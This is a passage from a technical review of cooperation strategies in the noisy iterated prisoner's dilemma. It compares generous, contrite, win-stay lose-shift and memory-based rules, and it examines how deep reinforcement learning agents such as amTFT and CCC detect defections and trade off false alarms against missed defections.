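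Imhof and colleagues calculated which strategies would dominate a population in the long run if mutations were rare. When payoffs had only a weak effect on reproduction, win-stay lose-shift prevailed over unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors if b was more than about three times c. Adding tit-for-tat lowered the threshold to twice c. Tit-for-tat never prevailed itself, but it quickly displaced defectors, who would otherwise have kept win-stay lose-shift from spreading.

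They then added generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 to a population of 10,000. When b was twice c, the population consisted of generous players 49% of the time, defectors 46% and win-stay lose-shift players 5%. Win-stay lose-shift players made up the population 93% of the time when b was 2.5 times c, and almost all of the time when it was three times c. Generosity therefore seems the better remedy when cooperation is worth relatively little, and win-stay lose-shift when it is worth a lot.

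### Contrition and good standing

Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat in a 1986 book on the evolution of rights and cooperation, and Boyd took up the idea in a 1989 paper on how mistakes can make strategies evolutionarily stable. It separates justified from unjustified defections by giving each player a standing, which is good or bad and changes after every round:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing afterwards.
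- A player who defects keeps its good standing if, before the move, it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing.
- Any other defection leaves the player in bad standing.

Both players begin in good standing. A contrite player cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is not. So it punishes unjustified defections, but after an unjustified defection of its own, it cooperates and accepts the punishment.

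| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | C | D (slip) | C | C |
| **B's move** | C | C | D | C |
| **In bad standing afterwards** | nobody | A | nobody | nobody |
| **Payoffs to A, B** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Up to round 3, the moves are the same as in a feud between two tit-for-tat players, but in round 4 A does not retaliate, because B's defection was justified. Each player earns 5 points over the two disturbed rounds instead of 6, so the pair loses only 2 points, split equally between the player who slipped and its partner. At ε = 1%, two contrite players cooperate 98% of the time and earn 2.98 each, close to the 2.99 that unconditional cooperators earn.

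Neither defectors nor unconditional cooperators can invade a population of contrite players. A partner that always defects is permanently in bad standing and earns about 1.07 per round at ε = 1%, the same as against tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators earn about 2.96 against a contrite player, slightly less than contrite players earn from each other, because they forgo the 5 points they would earn by punishing a slip. Boerlijst and colleagues show that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable whatever the exact payoffs, as long as execution errors are rare and the game is likely to continue.

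They also ran 100 simulations that started from a population of unconditional defectors, with a low rate of execution errors and random mutations. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 runs when defecting on a cooperator earned 5.5, and in 71 when it earned 3.5. These populations had no perception errors, however, and Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist when players also misread each other.

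A contrite player paired with an ordinary tit-for-tat player can repair only its own slips. When the contrite player slips, it accepts the punishment and cooperation resumes. But when the tit-for-tat player slips, the contrite player punishes it, the tit-for-tat player retaliates, and a feud begins. A generous player would eventually end the feud, whoever had started it.

### When the players disagree about who is at fault

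Contrition requires the players to agree on each other's standing. They will agree if they see the same moves, but a perception error makes them see different ones. For example, A might misread B's cooperation in round 2 as a defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | In bad standing, by A's record | In bad standing, by B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | nobody | nobody |
| 2 | C | C (A reads D) | B | nobody |
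| 3 | D | C | nobody | A |
| 4 | C | D | B | nobody |
| 5 | D | C | nobody | A |

In round 3, A defects to punish B, which is justified by A's record. B's record shows no earlier offence, so A's defection puts A in bad standing there, and B punishes it in round 4. A's record shows the earlier offence as already punished, so A treats B's defection as a new one. The players alternate defections until another error interrupts them, and each averages 2.5 per round, like two tit-for-tat players. Both apply the rule correctly throughout, but contrition doesn't stop the cycle because each player is in good standing by its own record.

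For the two firms that exchange files, contrition would therefore work after a server crash but not after a spam filter blocked a file, unless they shared a delivery log.

Deep agents that each estimate defections separately have no such log, so contrition alone would not help two of them recover from a false alarm.

### Punishing for longer before cooperating again

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied rules with longer memories. They required a rule to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, to recover from errors within a fixed number of rounds, and to punish a defection for a minimum number of rounds. With a one-round memory, only win-stay lose-shift meets all three requirements. With longer memories, the requirements lead to what they call all-or-none strategies, which cooperate only if the two players' moves matched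 in each of the last k rounds. Win-stay lose-shift is the case k = 1.

When k = 2, a slip leads to two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. Remembering more rounds makes the punishment longer. The deep agent amTFT also punishes for a set number of steps before returning to cooperation.

| Rounds remembered, k | Cooperation between two such players, ε = 1% | Payoff to each, ε = 1% | Payoff to a constant defector, no errors | Stable if b/c is at least |
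|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (win-stay lose-shift) | 97% | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 95% | 2.91 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 93% | 2.88 | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The second round of memory lowers each player's payoff by about 0.04 per round and a constant defector's payoff by 0.67. The third lowers each player's payoff by about the same amount again but the defector's by only 0.33, so the second is more worthwhile. Under the standard payoffs, the second round also makes defection unprofitable in the borderline case, because a single defection then earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating.

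Hilbe and colleagues also checked every deterministic rule with a two-round memory, at an error rate of 1%. For typical values of b/c, eleven of them were stable and sustained cooperation. Four behaved like the all-or-none rule with k = 2, four behaved like win-stay lose-shift, and three were versions of win-stay lose-shift that delay the punishment. In evolutionary simulations, players with a two-round memory began to cooperate much more once b exceeded 1.5c, whereas those with a one-round memory needed b to exceed 2c.

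A player can deter defectors without a long memory. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a generous player who forgives with probability q = 1/(k + 1) retaliates for k rounds on average, and so deters constant defection as well as the all-or-none player does. With k = 2, q is 1/3, and a constant defector earns 2.33 against either rule. The all-or-none player's advantage is that unconditional cooperators cannot gradually replace it. The timing of moves also seems to matter, since longer memory did little to increase cooperation when simulated players remembered how often each side had cooperated but not in which rounds.

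A player can get much the same effect by remembering one round and privately labelling its own defections to track how far the punishment has progressed. Boerlijst and colleagues describe such a rule, Prudent Pavlov, which usually acts like win-stay lose-shift but returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. Unlike a contrite player, it keeps no record of its partner's standing, so the two players cannot disagree about standing, and the rule repairs both execution and perception errors. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, it is stable when δ is above about 0.62. A constant defector can still exploit it every third round.

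### Friendly rivals

An all-or-none player always loses to a constant defector, however long its memory, because it keeps offering to cooperate. Some theorists have therefore looked for rules that restore cooperation with a copy of themselves but never do worse than their partner in the long run. Murase and Baek call such rules friendly rivals in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020). Among the deterministic rules with a two-round memory, 7,639 restore cooperation with a copy and 2,144 resist exploitation, but only eight do both.

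Yi, Baek and Choi found one of the eight in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. They also required the rule to exploit unconditional cooperators, so that these could not spread. No rule with a one-round memory passed all their tests, but four with a two-round memory did. These four differ only in how they respond when both players slip at once, and only one recovers. Under this rule, a player normally plays tit-for-tat, but after its own slip it does the opposite of its partner's last move until cooperation is restored or its partner has defected on it twice in a row.

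If A slips against a partner B using the same rule, A defects again in the next round while B retaliates. A then cooperates while B defects once more, after which both cooperate. A earns 5, 1 and 0 over the three disturbed rounds and B earns 0, 1 and 5. The pair loses 6 points, three times as much as two contrite players lose, but the rule needs no separate record of standing. A player needs to remember two rounds to recognise its own slips, because what tit-for-tat prescribed for its last move depends on what its partner did one round earlier.

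The repair procedure starts only when the player itself departs from its rule, so the partner cannot trigger it at will. This lets the rule forgive and still resist exploitation, even by a partner who knows it in advance. Like contrition, however, the rule does not detect perception errors. A player that misreads a cooperation doesn't know it has made a mistake, so it plays ordinary tit-for-tat and a feud starts. Yi, Baek and Choi calculate that the players return to cooperation after further execution errors, on a time scale of 1/ε rounds. They therefore consider the rule resilient only if perception errors occur much less often than once every 1/ε rounds.

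Repairing errors faster can also make a rule easier to exploit. *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) describes a group of cooperative rules that lose one point less than a more cautious version of tit-for-tat when recovering from an error, and therefore outperform it. But after a single accidental error, some other strategies can exploit these rules indefinitely by defecting again at the last step of each recovery instead of returning to cooperation.

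There are about 18 billion billion deterministic rules with three rounds of memory, and Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to find the friendly rivals among them. They concentrated on CAPRI, which people can easily describe. Its name stands for its five instructions: cooperate, accept punishment, punish, recover and, in all other cases, defect. The second instruction is contrition, based on recent moves.

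In the follow-up paper *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020), CAPRI was common in simulated populations across all the benefits and population sizes tested, while the success of each one-round rule depended on the conditions. In two-player games, CAPRI still became less common as benefits or populations grew, even though it never loses to its partner. One simple cooperative rule earned as much as CAPRI and could spread by chance, and win-stay lose-shift could then replace that rule.

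Longer memory may also fail to benefit the player who has it. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) let players with different memory capacities compete. Those with access to more complex strategies often did worse than those with simpler ones. Yet everyone did best when all players used the more complex strategies, so choosing how much to remember was itself a social dilemma.

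### Generosity, win-stay lose-shift and contrition compared

The table assumes that both players use the same rule, except in the last two rows.

| | Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | Win-stay lose-shift | Contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After an execution error** | Repair takes 3 rounds on average, counting the slip | Repair takes 2 rounds, counting the slip | Repair takes 2 rounds, counting the slip |
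| **After a perception error** | 2 disturbed rounds on average | 2 disturbed rounds | No repair until another error occurs |
| **Points the pair loses per slip** | 3 on average | 5 | 2 |
| **Payoff to each, execution errors at 1%** | 2.97 | 2.95 | 2.98 |
| **Payoff to a constant defector, no errors** | 2.33 | 3 | 1 |
| **Who can exploit it** | Constant defectors, though they would earn more by cooperating | Constant defectors, who earn as much as cooperators | Nobody, if both players see the executed moves |

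## False alarms when defection has to be estimated

The remedies described so far rely on a record that marks each round as a cooperation or a defection. A deep agent instead has to estimate how uncooperative its partner is being, and needs a threshold for deciding when to punish. Lowering the threshold reduces missed defections but causes more false alarms.

Agents differ in what they estimate. amTFT estimates how much the partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy. A newer agent, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, estimates how much value it lost because of the partner's action. CCC looks only at its own rewards.

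### amTFT: adding up the partner's gains

An amTFT agent comes out of training with cooperative and defecting policies for both players, so it can work out what a cooperative partner would have done in any state. While cooperating, the agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich built checks each of its partner's actions as follows:

1. It compares the action with the one that the cooperative policy prescribes. If they match, the debit for that step is zero.
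2. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from that state. In half of the simulations the partner starts with the action it actually took, and in the other half with the prescribed action. Both players then follow their cooperative policies for a fixed number of turns.
3. It subtracts the partner's average reward in the second half from its average reward in the first. The difference is the debit for that step.
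4. It adds the debit to a running total. When the total passes θ, it sets the total back to zero and starts a punishment phase, which it makes long enough to cost the partner more than the partner gained.

Suppose that in Coins the partner takes a coin of the agent's colour when the cooperative policy would have headed for a coin of the partner's own colour. The partner collects an average of 4.9 points in the simulations that start with the theft and 4.1 in those that start with the cooperative move. The debit is 0.8, slightly less than the 1 point the coin was worth, because the detour delayed the partner's next coin. If θ is 3, the fourth theft triggers a punishment phase.

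If estimates were perfect, θ could be zero, and the agent would punish any gain from deviating. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner would then do best to cooperate whenever the agent does, provided that mutual cooperation is sufficiently better than mutual defection. Real estimates contain errors, so θ has to be higher. With a higher θ, larger errors can occur without triggering punishment, but the partner can also gain more from deviating before the agent punishes it.

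The errors shrink as the number of simulations grows. If the partner's simulated reward has a standard deviation of 3 points, 50 simulations in each half estimate the debit with a standard error of 3 × √(2/50), or 0.6 points, which is more than half the value of a stolen coin. Halving the standard error takes four times as many simulations, and the agent has to run them during the game each time its partner does something unexpected.

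A learned Q function would take much less computation than simulation, but it tends to be least accurate where the agent needs it most. Cooperative players in Coins never take each other's coins, so their games contain no examples of theft to train a Q function on. Lerer and Peysakhovich added a second round of training, in which one player mixed cooperative, defecting and random behaviour while the other kept cooperating. The resulting Q function was good enough to maintain cooperation, though it did not work as well as simulation.

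### Why a running total crosses any fixed threshold

Errors in single debits matter less than their sum. Suppose the partner cooperates throughout but often takes a different route from the prescribed one, and each debit contains an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After t such steps, the error in the total has a standard deviation of σ√t, so the errors don't cancel out even though their mean is zero.

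If θ is 10σ, a single error is very unlikely to trigger an alarm. But the chance that the total has passed θ at some point is about 29% after 100 steps, 64% after 500 and 74% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the game continues. Raising θ only postpones the alarm. If θ doubles, it takes about four times as many steps for a false alarm to become equally likely.

A constant bias is worse because its accumulated error grows in proportion to t rather than √t. An overestimate of 0.05σ per debit is hard to notice in any one step, but after 400 steps it has added 20σ to the total, as much as the typical random error. With θ at 10σ, the first false alarm comes after about 210 steps on average, and doubling θ only doubles that time.

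The total can also drift downwards, and amTFT sets no lower limit on it. A partner that misses one of its own coins earns less than the cooperative policy would have, so its debit for that step is negative and acts as credit. If the total has fallen to −20σ, a partner that starts to defect can gain 30σ before the agent responds. The running total can therefore cause false alarms in one game and missed defections in another.

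### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation: a total that cannot fall below zero

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) changes both the estimate and how the agent adds it up. The agent does not see its partner's rewards or policy. It learns a Q function from its own rewards, then applies it from the partner's position to estimate what the partner stands to gain. Its cooperative Q function, Qᶜ, adds a weighted version of this estimate to the agent's own expected reward.

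After each step, the agent compares the value of what the partner did with the average value of what it would have done itself in the partner's place:

δₜ = average Qᶜ over its own cooperative choices − Qᶜ of the partner's actual action.

A positive δₜ means that the partner's action was worth less than expected. (This δₜ is unrelated to the discount factor δ.) The agent then updates its total, G:

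Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + δₜ).

When G passes the threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, sets G to zero and returns to cooperation. This one-sided cumulative sum comes from industrial quality control, where the statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 to detect when a production process had gone wrong.

Because G cannot fall below zero, a long run of good behaviour does not let a partner defect any more than it could at the start. But the floor makes false alarms more common when the errors average zero. A total without a floor can drift far below zero and then take a long time to reach θ, whereas a total with a floor is never more than θ away from an alarm. With θ at 10σ, the floor raises the chance of a false alarm within 100 steps from 29% to about 53%, and within 500 steps from 64% to about 99%. Over 10,000 steps, not counting time spent punishing, an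 agent would raise about 7 false alarms without the floor and about 80 with it.

False alarms can arise even if the Q function is perfect. If the partner uses the same cooperative policy as the agent and that policy is partly random, δₜ averages zero but varies from step to step, so G will eventually reach any fixed threshold.

Quality-control engineers usually deal with this by subtracting a small allowance from each new value before adding it to the total. Morri and colleagues' formula has no such allowance. The table shows the effect of adding one, calculated with a standard approximation for normally distributed errors and a threshold of 10σ.

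| Allowance per step | Average steps to a false alarm | Average steps to detect a partner whose defections add σ per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 11 |
| σ/4 | 2,100 | 14 |
| σ/2 | 141,000 | 20 |

Adding an allowance of σ/2 makes false alarms about a thousand times rarer and roughly doubles the time to detection. It also offsets any bias smaller than σ/2. But a partner can keep defecting on a small scale, because the agent will rarely notice defections that add less than the allowance per step.

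Morri and colleagues do not report how often their agent punished cooperative partners. False alarms were probably rare by the end of training in their three matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma, because by then the agent almost always cooperated with its partner, which was also learning. These games are an easy test for the detector because they have few actions and fixed payoffs, and a policy that has settled on one action produces a δₜ of zero whenever the partner takes that action too.

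### CCC: judging a partner by one's own rewards

Neither method works if the agent can't see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) designed CCC for this situation in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*. Their main example is Fishery, a game where two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature fish 3, so the players do best jointly if each leaves the young fish for the other. A player whose partner takes the young fish notices only that fewer mature ones arrive.

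The CCC agent decides how many points it should have by now. It simulates 32 games in which both players cooperate and 32 in which it cooperates and its partner defects, advancing all of them by one step for every step of the real game. It then calculates

threshold at step t = (1 − α) × (low percentile of its totals with a cooperator) + α × (its average total with a defector).

The agent cooperates while its actual total is above the threshold and defects while it is below. In Fishery, the threshold used the 10th percentile and a slack parameter α of 0.05. If, after some number of steps, the 10th percentile of the cooperative totals is 80 points and the average total with a defector is 20, the threshold is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77.

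The low percentile and the slack allow for bad luck, differences between starting positions, and a partner whose cooperative policy differs from the agent's own. Lowering the percentile or raising α reduces false alarms but increases missed defections. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents in Fishery and had randomly drawn policies play 1,000-step games. Agents' totals stayed mostly above the threshold with cooperative partners and soon fell below it with defecting partners. CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and defectors could not exploit them for long.

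Because the agent checks its total at every step, a threshold at the 10th percentile can cause false alarms in more than 10% of cooperative games. If rewards are independent from step to step and there is no slack, 10% of cooperative games are below the threshold at step 100 and 10% at step 1,000, but about 18% are below it at one or both of those steps. Counting every step would give a higher figure. However, each false alarm lasts only as long as the total stays below the threshold.

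CCC avoids the worst problem of a fixed θ because its threshold changes with the length of the game. Random variation in the agent's total grows with √t, while the points it loses to a constant defector grow with t, so a constant defector becomes easier to tell apart from a cooperator as the game goes on. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that CCC eventually settles into cooperation with a cooperator, and that a partner cannot profit in the long run from holding the agent's average reward below the threshold. The proof requires that any two policies lead to a stable average reward whatever the starting state.

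Detection can be slow, however. Suppose a defector reduces the agent's reward by an average of g points per step, and the reward has a standard deviation of σ per step. With the settings used in Fishery, the average exploited agent falls below the threshold after 1.64 × (σ/g)² steps. That is 164 steps if σ is ten times g, but almost 1,500 if it is thirty times g. Under CCC, a partner's earlier cooperation also delays the response. If σ is ten times g, a partner that has cooperated for 1,000 steps can then defect for about 560 steps before the average agent responds.

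### Coins: values against actions

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared four strategies in Coins, running 1,000 fixed-length games for each pairing. The grim agent treats any action other than the prescribed one as a defection. The table gives the average score of the player named in the row.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT | Against grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
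| **Defector** | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
| **Grim** | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

The grim agent never misses a defection, but its early false alarms make it score almost the same as the defector against every partner.

amTFT scores 63 with itself, so it loses only about 8% of what cooperation is worth. A partner earns 65 by cooperating with it and 32 by defecting. The agent pays for its tolerance when it meets a defector, scoring −14 where a defector would have scored 2.

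The pair totals suggest that false alarms do more damage when both players can punish. Two cooperators earn 136 points together, amTFT and a cooperator earn 134, and two amTFT agents earn 126. A cooperator does not respond to an undeserved punishment, but a second amTFT agent adds it to its running total and may punish in return. That would be a short retaliation spiral, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm it. In the same tournament's Pong games, two amTFT agents together lose no more than amTFT and a cooperator.

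### Pong with rare, large losses

Peysakhovich and Lerer then compared amTFT and CCC in the altered version of Pong. They also created a riskier version, in which the player who concedes loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, instead of always losing 2, so the expected loss is the same. They reused the 18 pairs of agents from the earlier Pong experiments. Games of the risky version lasted 1,000 steps.

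| Game | Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to two defectors | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pong** | Cooperator | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| **Risky Pong** | Cooperator | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

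In ordinary Pong, CCC did slightly better than amTFT on all three measures and needed much less computation. Two defectors scored −5.9 each. Relative to that baseline, amTFT lost about a quarter of the benefit of cooperation when it played itself, while CCC lost none.

In the risky version, amTFT lost more than half of that benefit when it played a copy of itself, but it still resisted defectors and rewarded cooperation. Its estimates became noisier because one simulated loss of 20 points can shift the average of a whole batch. Peysakhovich and Lerer mention that amTFT needs large batches in this game. The low self-play score probably reflects false alarms, though it also depends on how long each punishment lasted.

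Two CCC agents, by contrast, cooperated as well as two unconditional cooperators, but a partner gained 5.7 points by defecting on a CCC agent. In ordinary Pong, a defector scores about 12 times in a game against a cooperator. In the risky version, a player concedes ten times on average before losing any points, so a CCC agent may have no sign for most of the game that its partner is defecting. An amTFT agent can respond before it loses anything, because it judges each shot by its expected consequences.

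amTFT therefore accepted more false alarms in risky Pong and CCC accepted more missed defections. These are results for one setting of each agent, and neither balance is fixed. A higher θ would make amTFT more tolerant, and a higher percentile would make CCC more suspicious. To show that one detector was better, the researchers would have had to vary both settings and compare missed defections at the same rate of false alarms.

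### Choosing the false-alarm rate in advance

Statisticians can set a threshold that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the game lasts. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to repeated games in which players agree to choose their moves with certain probabilities but see only the moves. Cooperation with execution errors fits this description. At ε = 1%, a cooperative partner should defect in 1% of rounds.

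Each player keeps a score for the evidence against its partner, starting at 1. After each round, it uses the partner's past moves to estimate how likely the latest move was, divides this estimate by the move's agreed probability, and multiplies the score by the result. In a two-player game, each player punishes when its score reaches 2/γ, where γ is the limit on the chance of a false alarm by either player. If the partner keeps to the agreement, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 2/γ is at most γ/2. The chance that either player wrongly punishes the other is therefore at most γ. For a limit of 1%, each player punishes at a score of 200.

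Capitaine and colleagues also give an upper limit on the average time to detect a partner who deviates by a constant amount. This limit grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, so a much lower false-alarm rate delays detection only moderately. But a partner can still build up credit, as with a plain running total. In the example above, a partner who defects in the first two rounds is caught immediately because the score jumps to more than 3,000. If the partner first plays 1,000 rounds with the expected 10 defections, the score falls to about 0.008, and the estimated chance of a defection is so close to 1% that another defection barely changes it. The partner could then defect about 17 times in a row before the score reached 200.

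Capitaine and colleagues' second method therefore divides the game into batches of rounds and tests each batch separately, so that old good behaviour can't hide new defections. It works against any pattern of deviation, whereas the guarantees for the first method assume that the partner deviates in the same way throughout. But each batch adds a risk of a false alarm, so the player can no longer limit the risk for the whole game. The floor in Reciprocal Q-Augmentation involves the same compromise, because forgetting the past removes credit but makes false alarms more likely over time.

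Deep agents cannot use these tests unchanged. The tests compare move frequencies with agreed probabilities, so in Coins they would count a different route to the same coin as a deviation, as the grim agent does. A usable version would have to test estimated gains or losses instead, and any bias in those estimates would undermine the guarantee. Capitaine and colleagues suggest extending the batch method to test payoffs.

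### What later work has measured

Neither Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper on amTFT nor their paper on CCC measures false alarms under controlled action noise. A controlled test would replace a cooperative partner's actions at random at a known rate, such as 1%, and count how often the agent punished. Later papers offer partial evidence, but no one seems to have run this test yet.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) contains the most direct report of false alarms. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues reused amTFT and found that long simulations made the debit much more variable and led the agent to detect defections that had not happened. They stopped simulating the debit and compared only the immediate rewards from the partner's actual action and the cooperative one. This reduces the noise but presumably misses defections that pay off several steps later.

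Stastny and colleagues also found a kind of false alarm that better estimates would not prevent. In a version of Coins where the most profitable form of cooperation benefits one player more, they trained some agents to maximise the total reward and others to limit inequality as well. The total-maximising agents treated some of the fairer agents' actions as defections and punished them. On a scale where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best outcome under either principle, one such pairing scored 0.12, compared with 0.82 when both players maximised the total. The score rose to 0.91 when the punishing agent first checked whether its partner was following the other principle. But a partner that keeps to its own principle can exploit a player that is willing to switch.

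Other researchers have trained networks to recognise defection directly. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) trained a network on examples of full cooperation and full defection, then tested it on partners whose degree of cooperation ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The network's estimates were close to the true values in two games. The test checked estimates of a partner's policy against known behaviour, but an agent would still need to decide how low an estimate justifies punishment.

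Accurate detection may matter a great deal. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested two tit-for-tat agents, one that was told how cooperative the others were and one that had to estimate it. The agent that had to estimate struggled to protect itself and to give others a reason to cooperate. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), Tang, Kong and colleagues used a network that predicts which of a partner's possible actions would hurt the agent most. When they removed the network, the players' combined reward in the game Coins fell from 24.6 to 0.01.

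Tang and colleagues' agent counts an action as a defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability, which is 25% when there are four actions. Since the probabilities add up to 100%, at least one action must exceed this threshold unless all four are equal. The agent will therefore class some action as a defection in almost every state, including states where nothing the partner can do would cause much harm. Its good results in Coins suggest that partners learned to avoid those actions, but a partner with different habits might face many undeserved punishments.

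Some theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming a reliable detector. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), for instance, assumes a minimum precision in separating defection from cooperation. Without measured error rates, it is hard to know which deep agents would meet this requirement.

Random actions would probably affect amTFT and Reciprocal Q-Augmentation in opposite ways. A wasted step in Coins usually lowers the partner's own reward, so amTFT would record a negative debit and become slower to detect real defections. The same step makes the partner's action worth less than the agent expected, so Reciprocal Q-Augmentation would count it as evidence of defection and move closer to a false alarm.

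## Accident or intention: inferring what the partner meant

A player can know exactly what a partner gained by defecting and still not know whether the partner meant to defect. Generous tit-for-tat avoids the question by forgiving a fixed share of all defections. A player that could tell accidents from deliberate defections would do better to forgive the accidents and punish the rest. Players can't observe intentions, but they can estimate them from the partner's record and the error rate.

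### The odds that one defection was an accident

Suppose the partner means to cooperate with probability p, and execution errors flip its move with probability ε. An observed defection can come about in two ways. Either the partner meant to cooperate and slipped, which has probability pε, or it meant to defect and succeeded, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). The probability that the defection was an accident is therefore

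pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

This is more than one half when pε is greater than (1 − p)(1 − ε). The right-hand side multiplies out to 1 − p − ε + pε, so the condition reduces to

p > 1 − ε.

A single defection is more likely to be accidental than intentional only if the partner intends to defect less often than errors occur. The table gives the probability that a defection was accidental for several values.

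| Partner means to cooperate | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 16% | 50% | 68% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

Even when a partner intends to cooperate 95% of the time, about five in six of its defections are deliberate if the error rate is 1%. That share rises as errors become rarer.

Between two tit-for-tat players at ε = 1%, one undeserved punishment can start a feud that lasts 50 rounds, while overlooking one deliberate defection loses the agent a few points. An agent facing a tit-for-tat partner should therefore forgive a defection that it thinks was probably deliberate, unless forgiving it would encourage more defections.

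Evidence builds up quickly if the partner's intention stays the same for several rounds. At ε = 5%, each defection divides the odds of a cooperative intention by 19, and each cooperation multiplies them by 19. Starting from odds of 99 to 1, one defection lowers them to about 5 to 1, and a second lowers them to about 1 to 4. If the partner cooperates in between, the odds return to 99 to 1 before the second defection. This supports the lenient approach of waiting for a second defection before punishing.

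### Derived Belief Strategy: noise as a break in a pattern

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, judge intentions without calculating probabilities of this kind. They took the idea from a story about the First World War. During a lull in the fighting, a salvo landed near British troops, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau suggest the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour.

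The program Derived Belief Strategy keeps four rules about its partner, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The initial rules describe a partner that plays tit-for-tat. When the partner responds to the same outcome in the same way several times in a row, the program records that response as a firm rule, such as "after mutual cooperation, the partner cooperates".

If the partner then breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule for the time being and starts counting violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds a threshold, the program treats the partner's behaviour as changed and starts learning new rules. It searches ahead for the moves that would earn it the most if its current rules were correct, so it keeps cooperating with a partner whose defections it still treats as noise.

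The best version of the program used a threshold of four. A lower threshold would have caused many false alarms, because errors cluster by chance. At the 10% noise level for which Au and Nau designed the program, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds, a 16% chance of three in a row and a 1.8% chance of four.

The program came third of 165 in a 2005 tournament, and its moves suggest it could tell partners apart. Against programs outside colluding teams, it reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, about the same as tit-for-two-tats (55%) and far more than tit-for-tat (33%). But it cooperated with a defecting partner in only 15% of rounds, versus 20% for each of the other two.

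Players in this tournament could not see whether noise had changed their own moves. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a round in which one player chooses to cooperate and the other to defect, but noise turns the first player's move into a defection. The first player thinks its partner exploited it, while the second sees mutual defection. Contrition is useless here because a player never learns that noise has changed its move. Derived Belief Strategy handles this by treating a partner's brief retaliation for such an unseen defection as more noise.

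Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit this tolerance by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally passing off a deliberate defection as an accident. The resetting count makes this easy, because a partner with an established record of cooperation could defect in every third round without the count ever passing one. In a game without errors, the partner would average 3.67 points per round and the program 2. Au, Kraus and Nau later turned the method into a filter that can be added to any existing strategy, and tested it in two other repeated games.

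### Hidden intentions and noisy moves

Mahadew and Shock model the game as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the true state and uses probabilities to infer it from observations. The state is the pair of moves the players intended, and the observation is the pair they made. Because the agent knows ε, it can calculate how likely each observation is for each pair of intentions.

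The agent doesn't know how its partner decides what to do. For each pair of intentions, it estimates how often the partner means to cooperate in the next round, starting from a neutral guess and adding to its counts as it plays. It then plans several rounds ahead using active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience that scores each plan by its expected payoff and by how much the agent would learn. The agent may therefore cooperate partly to find out whether its partner will reciprocate.

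An agent that plans over h rounds can consider all the defections in those rounds together. Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations for k defections. One is that the partner meant to cooperate in every round, which has a prior probability of pʰ, so that all k defections were accidents. The other is that it meant to defect in every round, to which they give the remaining probability, 1 − pʰ. The cooperative explanation is more likely when

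pʰ/(1 − pʰ) × (ε/(1 − ε))²ᵏ⁻ʰ > 1.

Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the largest number of defections that the agent will put down to noise:

k* = ½ (h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε]), rounded down.

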